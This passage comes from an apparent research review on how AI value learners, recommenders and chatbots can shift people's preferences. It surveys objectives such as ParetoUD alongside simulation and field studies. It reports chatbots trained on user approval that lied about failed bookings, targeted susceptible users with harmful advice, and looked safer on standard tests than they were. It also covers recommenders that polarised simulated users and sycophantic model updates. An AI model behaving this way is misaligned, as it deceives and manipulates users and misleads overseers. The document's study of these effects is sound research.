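where EU_θ is the total score that a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give, and a state is reachable if some policy of the system could bring it about. Inaction always passes, since the test compares it with itself. To avoid settling for inaction when something better is available, the system must also choose a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other acceptable policy is at least as good for every self and better for one. Together the two conditions give the objective its name, ParetoUD.

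The test extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, under which a nudge is acceptable if people agree both before and after it that it is beneficial. Asking Bob only afterwards would not be enough, because a nudge that manipulated him would also have changed his verdict on it.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which ParetoUD does permit action. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor likes both careers equally, Taylor the cook prefers cooking, and Taylor the teacher prefers teaching. The situation is normatively ambiguous, but all three versions of Taylor agree that remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

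The rule does not let Diana's trainer nudge her. Over ten steps, the energetic Diana would score nudging at 1,000 and inaction at −1,000, a gain of 2,000 points. The tired Diana would score them at −1,000 and 100, so she vetoes the nudge. She could veto it even if she lost only one point. The rule cannot weigh her loss against the other Diana's gain because it does not assume that their points are comparable. It therefore avoids the assumption that made the real-time objective so troublesome, but it also lets any one self block everything.

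The number of vetoes also grows with the system's power, because every state the system could bring about gets one, including states that nobody would enter without it. A very persuasive assistant could in principle turn Alice into someone who hated exercise, vegetables and doctors, and that possible Alice would have a veto over any help with her health. Designers could exclude her as an unreasonable judge, but they would then be deciding whose standard applies, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid. Carroll and colleagues say that if no action is unambiguously good, designers might reconsider whether to build the system.

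Carroll and colleagues don't discuss Dana's case, but the test is easy to apply to it. Her two rankings order 3% and 10% differently, but both put 0% last, so the result depends on what happens if the assistant does nothing.

| What Dana saves if the assistant does nothing | What ParetoUD allows |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% or 10% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |

If Dana would otherwise save nothing, either contribution is acceptable under both of her rankings. ParetoUD allows both, so the assistant has as much power to select between them as it did before. The same is true of Taylor's career. If Dana's employer has already enrolled her at 3% or 10%, any change is unacceptable under one of her rankings, so the employer has made the choice. ParetoUD reliably rules out only 0%, which she would not have chosen anyway.

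It is also often unclear what counts as doing nothing. Social media researchers have compared recommenders with a chronological feed, random recommendations, another recommender and no platform. The choice of baseline could change which influences we judge acceptable.

### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran object that a rule like ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they try to govern it with their proposal, *Constructive Alignment*. The system estimates how good a whole course of events would be for the person's well-being, then looks for the best policy that respects five constraints, which they call meta-preferences.

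| Constraint | What it requires | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among the person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | How to measure conflict, and the limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened | When the end comes, and how much regret is acceptable |
| Bounded influence | The person's expected preferences stay close to those under a baseline policy | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
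| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences do not grow, on average | What evidence settles the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | How to measure a person's control over their future |

None of the eight objectives could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's unless a designer singled out a different self in each. Reflective endorsement can't distinguish them either, because Bob is happy to have been converted, just as the energetic Diana is glad of the nudge. Epistemic integrity can, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise gives Diana none. This criterion improves on the scores by adding information about beliefs that they left out.

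Facts do not settle every case, though. Suppose the system uses only accurate information to turn Bob into a devoted collector of expensive watches. His goals and identity may fit together well, and he may end up with no regrets. The main barrier to this change is then the limit on influence, which depends on how far the designers allow his preferences to move. A limit loose enough for Diana to become a keen runner may also be loose enough for Bob to become a collector.

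The limit on influence has technical problems too. Kanwal and Tran say it restricts how quickly preferences may shift, but their formula measures the person's distance from the baseline at each moment, not the change since the previous moment. Someone who changed very slowly would eventually break the limit, while someone whose preferences swung rapidly near the baseline would not. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system equally likely to push a person towards either political extreme could leave the average unchanged and so appear to have no influence. Unriggable learning has the same weakness, as the chess example showed.

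Kanwal and Tran do not claim to avoid choosing a standard. They describe the five constraints as one possible set, and they leave the baseline, measures and limits open as "normative commitments" for others to examine. They accept that comparing against no intervention works for preventing manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where leaving a person's preferences to develop on their own may do harm. For education, they suggest the right comparison might be a human tutor.

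The quantity the system maximises is also a choice. Kanwal and Tran define it as the person's true experienced well-being, which combines objective flourishing with the satisfaction of preferences. The system can only estimate this quantity. True experienced well-being is also close to what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged objective, because somebody has to decide what flourishing includes and how much weight it gets relative to what the person wants.

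## Preference shifts in recommender systems and trained chatbots

The system gains by converting Bob to conspiracy theories because his scores were chosen to produce that result. The example doesn't show whether a system that learns by trial and error would find such a strategy, or whether real people's preferences can be changed in ways that benefit it. Designers reward a recommender for clicks or watch time. Training reinforces whatever raises that reward, which could include changing users' tastes, even though the designers don't ask for this.

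### Recommenders that found the shift

Early evidence came from simulations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a system that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Ordinary training often keeps the system from learning the second method, because the algorithm gets no information about how its recommendations affect later accuracy. Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop that trained several recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The outer loop still selected for accuracy, but it could now favour recommenders whose users had become easier to predict. The simulated users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further than they did without the outer loop. Moving the recommenders between groups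 of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, removed the incentive in two simple test problems but didn't work well for content recommendation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows someone 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own. The trained recommender first identified which side a user was on. It then showed them mostly posts from the other side, which got few clicks, and later gained clicks from the polarisation this caused. It did this to every simulated user except the centrist. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one. Suppose ten right-wing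 posts were enough to raise this user's click rate on left-wing posts to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Compared with showing only left-wing posts at the original click rate, the recommender would lose three clicks over those ten posts and gain seven over the remaining 20.

In both simulations, the researchers built in the effect that the recommender exploited. The results therefore show that a learner can find a preference shift that increases its reward where one exists, but not that real users' preferences can be shifted this way. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, proof that a recommender exploits user tampering would have to show that it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Researchers can remove that effect in a simulation, but not on a live platform.

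### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers predict how a new recommender would change people before they release it. In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item of content is a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user, uₜ·x. The recommender shows a slate (a selection of items), and the user picks an item with probability proportional to

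(share of the slate taken up by x) × exp(β × uₜ·x)

This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and a higher β again means less random choices.

Preferences are not directly observable, so the method estimates them in three steps:

1. Collect records of the slates people saw and the items they picked.
2. Train a neural network to infer a person's current preferences from their history. The choice formula turns each inference into a prediction of the next pick, and training improves the network until its predictions fit the records.
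3. Let the new recommender choose a slate, predict what the person would pick, add both to the history, and repeat.

The result is a forecast of how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet. To decide which changes are suspicious, Carroll and colleagues choose two "safe shifts" that they are willing to trust, and penalise departures from them. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start; in the other, they develop as they would if the person saw random items, which stands in for having no recommender. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for whatever the user picks: its value under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random items. An item that only the changed person would enjoy scores well on the first and badly on the other two.

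They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Everyone starts near 130°, but choices are less random around 80° and 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people there. The table gives average scores per user. (The totals are the published ones, which differ slightly from the sums of the rounded scores.)

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Total |
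|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35% worse in total than the myopic one, which considers only the next step. The myopic one scored 40% worse than the penalised reinforcement-learning system. The unpenalised system got the most engagement, but with content that was worth nothing to users by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon was only a partial safeguard.

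The 40% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the penalised system was trained to maximise the same total used in the comparison. The result shows that a recommender can learn to respect the penalty, but not that its users are better off. The penalty also reduced engagement under reinforcement learning by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, but a platform that sells advertising might disagree.

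These scores also assume that the researchers know exactly how users change. When they trained on the learned user model instead, the penalised system still scored far higher on the true simulated users, 15.52 to 3.36. But under the learned model, the unpenalised system scored 7.17, more than twice its true score. A designer who relied on that model would have ranked the two systems correctly but greatly underestimated how poorly the unpenalised one did.

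The simulation makes a problem easy to find, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards changing people's preferences, and their simulated users adopt preferences that the content they expect to see will satisfy. The method also requires a formula for how preferences turn into choices, although its estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers gave it a wrong one. A more serious difficulty for constructed preferences is that the model gives each person only one set of preferences at a time. Dana has two rankings, and the method would probably record whichever one the recommender's presentation brought out.

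### Chatbots and simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies these users liked and away from those they disliked.

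The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics. In all four, the simulated users sometimes rewarded bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In the travel conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

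Only some of these behaviours involve changing what people want. A chatbot that agrees with someone's politics wins approval by repeating a view they already hold, and one that lies about a booking misleads them about a fact. Talking someone out of a trip is closer to an induced preference shift. So is the behaviour in the advice conversations, where users began undecided. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice because users who made that choice gave better ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic.

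In the emotional-support conversations, they then reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. The other 98% rated sound advice higher. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from details of their background, even when nothing there described them as gullible, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It got good ratings from both groups, and the harm would barely show in an average over all users.

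The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety training.** Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. The chatbot did better on standard safety tests, however, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the data.** A second language model removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and steered people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

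Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter people or agree with them) often missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same on them as the original. The models are now old and small (the largest has 27 billion parameters), and no real people took part. But the targeting result depends on only a few real users rewarding harmful replies, which is more plausible than most users doing so.

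### Chatbots and real approval

Companies have since trained chatbots on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues did this at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight produced 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a larger weight produced 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies.

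The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot had learned to end conversations. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one.

This resembles selection more than lasting change. The chatbot created the moment when people tend to express approval, much as Dana's assistant could ask the question that gets the answer easiest for it to satisfy. Han and colleagues measured hearts, and nothing in their results suggests that people wanted anything different afterwards.

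OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then began to withdraw it three days later. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Since several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

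In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But optimizing for long-term outcomes can increase a chatbot's incentive to influence users as well as reduce it, and months of using a chatbot partly shape how satisfied someone is with it.

Training on approval doesn't always have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a fixed reward makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the original model's highest-scoring replies, so the outcome depends on the feedback. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work that found sycophancy in models before any preference training, and a later attempt that failed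 to find it in OpenAI's untuned models. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it.

### What feeds change in practice

A feed can change what people see, what they click on, and what they want or believe. Platforms constantly measure the first two. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that was trained by reinforcement learning on users' feedback and raised watch time by 0.61% in a live test. The report treats this feedback as a direct reflection of "real user preferences", but watch time would rise whether the system served people's existing tastes better or gave them new ones.

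*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In a week-long campaign in 2022, the platform promoted clips of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. It showed them between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of its users. Those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

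Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed a taste for celebrity videos that the recommender had underestimated, so it began to show more of them. If so, the campaign changed the recommender's estimates of people's preferences without changing the preferences themselves. But the researchers measured viewing, and the records could look similar if people had grown to like celebrity videos by watching more of them. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models playing film viewers gave action and horror films higher ratings after a recommender had shown them nothing else, but simulations can't settle the question because real viewers might not react that way.

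Surveys can measure attitudes more directly. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that promoted things like constructive posts or reliable news.

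| Experiment | What people saw | How much they used the platform | Attitudes that changed | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | More conservative posts, fewer from traditional media | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Party loyalty, hostility between parties, well-being |
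| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | No significant change | None | Any of the attitudes above, or well-being |
| Stray and colleagues, five rankings combined | More constructive posts or news | Facebook down 0.37 minutes a day, Reddit down 0.2, X up 0.32 | Hostility between parties down 0.03 standard deviations | Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence |

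The changes in attitude were small. Hostility fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues could alter only desktop feeds, and they expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankings. Earlier experiments with Meta found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds, fewer posts from like-minded sources, or the removal of reshared posts.

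Whom people follow can affect their political views, as can the way a platform ranks posts. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used paid quizzes to get young American adults to follow progressive-minded video creators, and the participants' policy views moved to the left. Because the researchers chose whom people followed, the result shows that exposure can change attitudes, but not that an algorithm would learn to use exposure to change them.

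The feed experiments have the same gap. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because they attract engagement, in which case the change in people's views could be a side effect that doesn't benefit the platform. None of these experiments tested whether the change in views raised later engagement, or whether the algorithm had learned to recommend posts for that reason. Researchers would also need evidence of both to show user tampering.

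The difference between switching X's algorithm on and off also makes it harder to measure influence against a baseline. People who switched it on started to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users keep following such accounts after they leave the algorithmic feed, which helps to explain why switching it off had no detectable effect. (Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may not be typical.) If this explanation is right, taking a recommender away from people who have used it for years won't let researchers learn what those people would have wanted without it.

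## Experiments on how conversations with AI shift preferences

A chatbot can influence people more directly than a feed can, because it can raise some considerations and omit others while people are still making up their minds. Several experiments from 2026 measured the effects of such conversations. Unlike the chatbots that learned from users' ratings, the AI systems in these experiments were not rewarded for changing people's preferences. The results therefore show how much conversations with AI can shift preferences, but not whether a value-learning AI would learn to shift them.

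### A chatbot that took no side

Most earlier research tested AI systems that took a side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes experiments in which people wrote with an assistant biased towards one side of a debate and later reported attitudes closer to that side. Most people didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant shifted people's attitudes more than the same suggestions in static text. Teng and colleagues found that five minutes with a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

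Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could influence people's values without taking a side. They showed 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit, one at a time, and asked them to write advice on each. All three set personal interests against obligations to other people. One was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who liked their current city.

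For the second dilemma, 150 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes about what to recommend. The researchers instructed all three chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action, argue for a value or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no values. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. No participants used AI for the first or third dilemma.

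After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. It describes various people, and respondents rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6. The researchers split its 57 descriptions into three sets of 19, so that nobody saw the same one twice. They then grouped the ratings into four broad values:

- **Openness to change (OC):** independence and new experiences.
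- **Self-enhancement (SE):** achievement and power.
- **Conservation (CO):** security and tradition.
- **Self-transcendence (ST):** concern for other people and for nature.

The first two make up personal focus and the last two social focus. The main score is the difference between them, weighted by the number of descriptions in each group:

(4 × OC + 3 × SE)/7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST)/10

Someone who averages 4 on the personal descriptions and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about where all the groups started. Rating every description a point higher would leave the score unchanged, so the score measures which values matter more to someone, regardless of how generously they rate.

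People's scores might have changed even without a chatbot, because they had read a new dilemma, written more advice and answered questions about values a second time. The comparison group, who read the fixed text, had done all this too and had also seen AI-written considerations. Rahman and colleagues therefore subtracted this group's change from the change in each chatbot group.

On this measure, ChatGPT shifted people towards personal focus by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations), Claude by 0.38 (0.46) and Gemini by 0.31 (0.37). Most of the change came from people rating self-enhancement higher. Their ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

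By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. Roughly a third of this shrinkage came from the comparison group, whose scores drifted towards personal focus. The chatbot users moved most of the way back towards the comparison group, but did not fully return to where they had started. The experiment can't show whether the effect faded with time or because a new dilemma brought other values to mind.

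People who used a chatbot spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time to think. Rahman and colleagues also didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether the shift in values changed anyone's advice. They suggest the chatbots share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

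The result resembles the effect described by query theory, in which a question affects an answer by changing which reasons come to mind. The result also creates a problem for a value learner that discusses a decision with someone and then records their values, because the record would partly reflect the discussion. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, separately from it, or again after a delay.

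### A month of personal conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a change that built up over a longer period. The researchers studied 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both a chatbot and a human, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

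| Topics of conversation | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points among people who discussed personal topics, significantly more than the 1.5 points among those who discussed non-personal ones. Both groups used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference. The share fell by 5.4 points in the free-choice group, which was not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

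Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because others missed surveys or daily tasks. People who disliked talking to a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group, although the analysis adjusted for this difference. The researchers asked people about their preferences but didn't track whom they turned to. The last survey was on day 28, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

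Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people talked about a recent emotional experience for five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to an AI or a human stranger, regardless of which they had said they preferred. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

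It would be easy to conclude that the AI had won people over. But about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had wanted one in the first place, as had about 62% of those assigned to a human. The share choosing AI therefore hardly changed after a conversation with an AI, and fell by about 17 points after a conversation with a human. Most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger. (The comparison is rough, because the second question was about a future experience.)

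After talking to an AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. On Plott's view, they had discovered how well an AI met a need they already had. The conversations may instead have changed what they wanted from a confidant. Both explanations fit the results, but only the second involves a change in underlying preferences.

In the 28-day study, people were more likely to choose AI at the end if their chatbot had often validated their feelings. This doesn't show that validation caused the change, since people who already wanted support from an AI may have shared more feelings for it to validate.

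### Advice about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered about 420 people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers would split any winner's prize as that person had decided, so the decision could cost people money, unlike simply saying they would choose a chatbot. Before deciding, some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody.

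People gave an average of £25.80 after advice from AI, £28.30 after advice from a human and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. But the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence of no effect. The experiment doesn't rule out a change of a few pounds.

The AI mostly went along with what people planned to do, which is a likelier explanation for its small effect than a lack of trust. It affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people rated it as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those advisers. The researchers had told it to discuss only the donation decision and hadn't instructed it to push people towards giving more or less. When they asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave away the full £97 in all 20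 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90.

An AI that tries to raise donations can succeed, at least briefly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI systems raised more, but about four and a half months later neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The two experiments differ in several ways, including the sums at stake, but they suggest that an AI's goal matters more than how much people trust it.

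### Covert argument and open persuasion

A system could also try to change people's views gradually, without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

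Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open conversation was meant to persuade from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weaker. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Their reasoning is less reassuring about a value learner that people ask for help with a decision. Dana can avoid economic policy when she talks to her savings assistant, but she has to discuss pensions if she wants its help setting one up.

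A large immediate effect may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, months after they had discussed policy issues with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion as the AI effect, about 3 points would remain.

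People may lose confidence in a view without adopting the opposite one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes personalised conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but showed no sign of being able to increase it. This could matter for value learning, because people who are less sure of a view may be more easily swayed by how a question is worded.

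An AI can change people's opinions by giving them information, without trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only gave facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade without evidence was less effective. People who change their minds because of new information may want the same things as before but know more about how to get them.

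Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's persuasive power in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. If so, large experimental effects are a poor guide to how much ordinary use changes people's opinions.

### What an interview leaves out

A system might interview people at length to find out what they already want, rather than try to change them. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 46 adults. In an interview lasting about an hour, an AI asked each person ten open questions about their life and character, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers. Participants then responded to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to divide something fairly, and a language model tried to predict their responses.

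| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten core questions | 39.5% |
| The full interview, with follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary | 38.8% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation gave the model almost no useful information about people's choices. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions to each person also made little difference. Among the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-ups, accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

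To find out why, Su and colleagues had a second AI model examine the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. They then had the model read the interviews without seeing anyone's answers. It found relevant evidence for about half of the choices, but that evidence favoured the person's own answer only 35% of the time. Guessing the most common answer would have been right for 48% of the same choices.

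The interviews did contain information about personality. Given two guesses per person, the predictor identified people's self-reported Myers–Briggs type 54% of the time with the follow-ups included, up from 33% without them. But someone might explain at length that they value loyalty without revealing whether they would lie to protect a friend.

Su and colleagues conclude that interviewers should ask about situations closer to the decisions they want to predict. That may help, but preference construction suggests that some participants may have had no view on a dilemma until they read it, in which case the interview could not have revealed one. Participants answered the dilemmas only once, so we can't tell how often they would have given the same answers again. If their answers would often have changed, even a perfect interviewer could not have predicted their choices reliably.

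### Clarifying questions and less careful checking

Assistants also ask short questions before recommending something. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect what people do with the recommendation in *Is That Clear?*. They gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, and followed their choices. The other half got a recommendation straight away.

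Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. In one task, someone needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation unchanged | 46% | 60% |
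| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a different option they personally preferred | 19% | 11% |

The last row suggests that the questions helped the assistant match people's preferences. People also felt better understood, but they checked its recommendations less carefully, especially on subjects the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned one of those subjects and 43% when it concerned something else, which is close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions.

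Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving a personalised answer, because the questions were always followed by a personalised answer. They also used invented tasks, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

The experiment didn't test whether the questions changed anyone's preferences, but it suggests a problem for value learners. If a value learner treats acceptance as evidence that it has understood someone, it can produce some of that evidence just by asking questions. Dana might accept a 3% contribution partly because the assistant asked what she could spare, and she might look less closely at how much it would leave her to live on at 70.

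### Preferences, opinions and momentary emphasis

The experiments measured different things, so their effect sizes don't belong on a single scale of how much AI changes what people want.

| What the researchers measured | Kind of outcome | Result at the last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people would confide in (Shi and colleagues) | Preference | Changed after 28 days of use |
| How much to give to charity (Maier and colleagues) | Preference, with money at stake | No significant change straight after the advice |
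| Views on an economic policy (Velez and colleagues) | Opinion | 1 point after eight weeks of covert argument |
| Views on policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Opinion | 1.9 points after several months |
| Personal against social values (Rahman and colleagues) | Momentary emphasis | No detectable difference by the next task |

The 28-day study comes closest to showing an induced preference shift, but participants may instead have learned that AI was better company than they expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted after the study ended. The lottery experiment is a better test of what people do when a choice could cost them money, but its AI adviser wasn't set up to change their decisions.

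A person's opinion of a policy depends on both what they believe it would do and what outcomes they prefer. Someone who stops supporting a tax after hearing that it would raise less money than they thought may still want the same outcomes as before. The political experiments show that people's answers changed, but not whether the change was in their beliefs, their preferences or both.

Rahman and colleagues found the shortest-lived shift, but a value learner wouldn't need a longer one to select which preference it satisfied. The shift would only need to last until the person answered. If talking to the assistant made Dana briefly care more about having money to spend now, she might ask for 3%, and the assistant could set her contribution before the effect wore off. She might then save 3% for years.

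## Which preference counts when frames disagree

Dana ranks a 3% contribution first when her savings assistant asks what she can spare, and 10% first when it asks what she wants to live on at 70. The assistant could record everything she says and still have no basis for choosing between them. Economists face the same difficulty when they judge policies by people's choices and those choices depend on the frame. Behavioural welfare economics, which deals with such cases, has produced several rival rules, some of which would let the assistant set either contribution.

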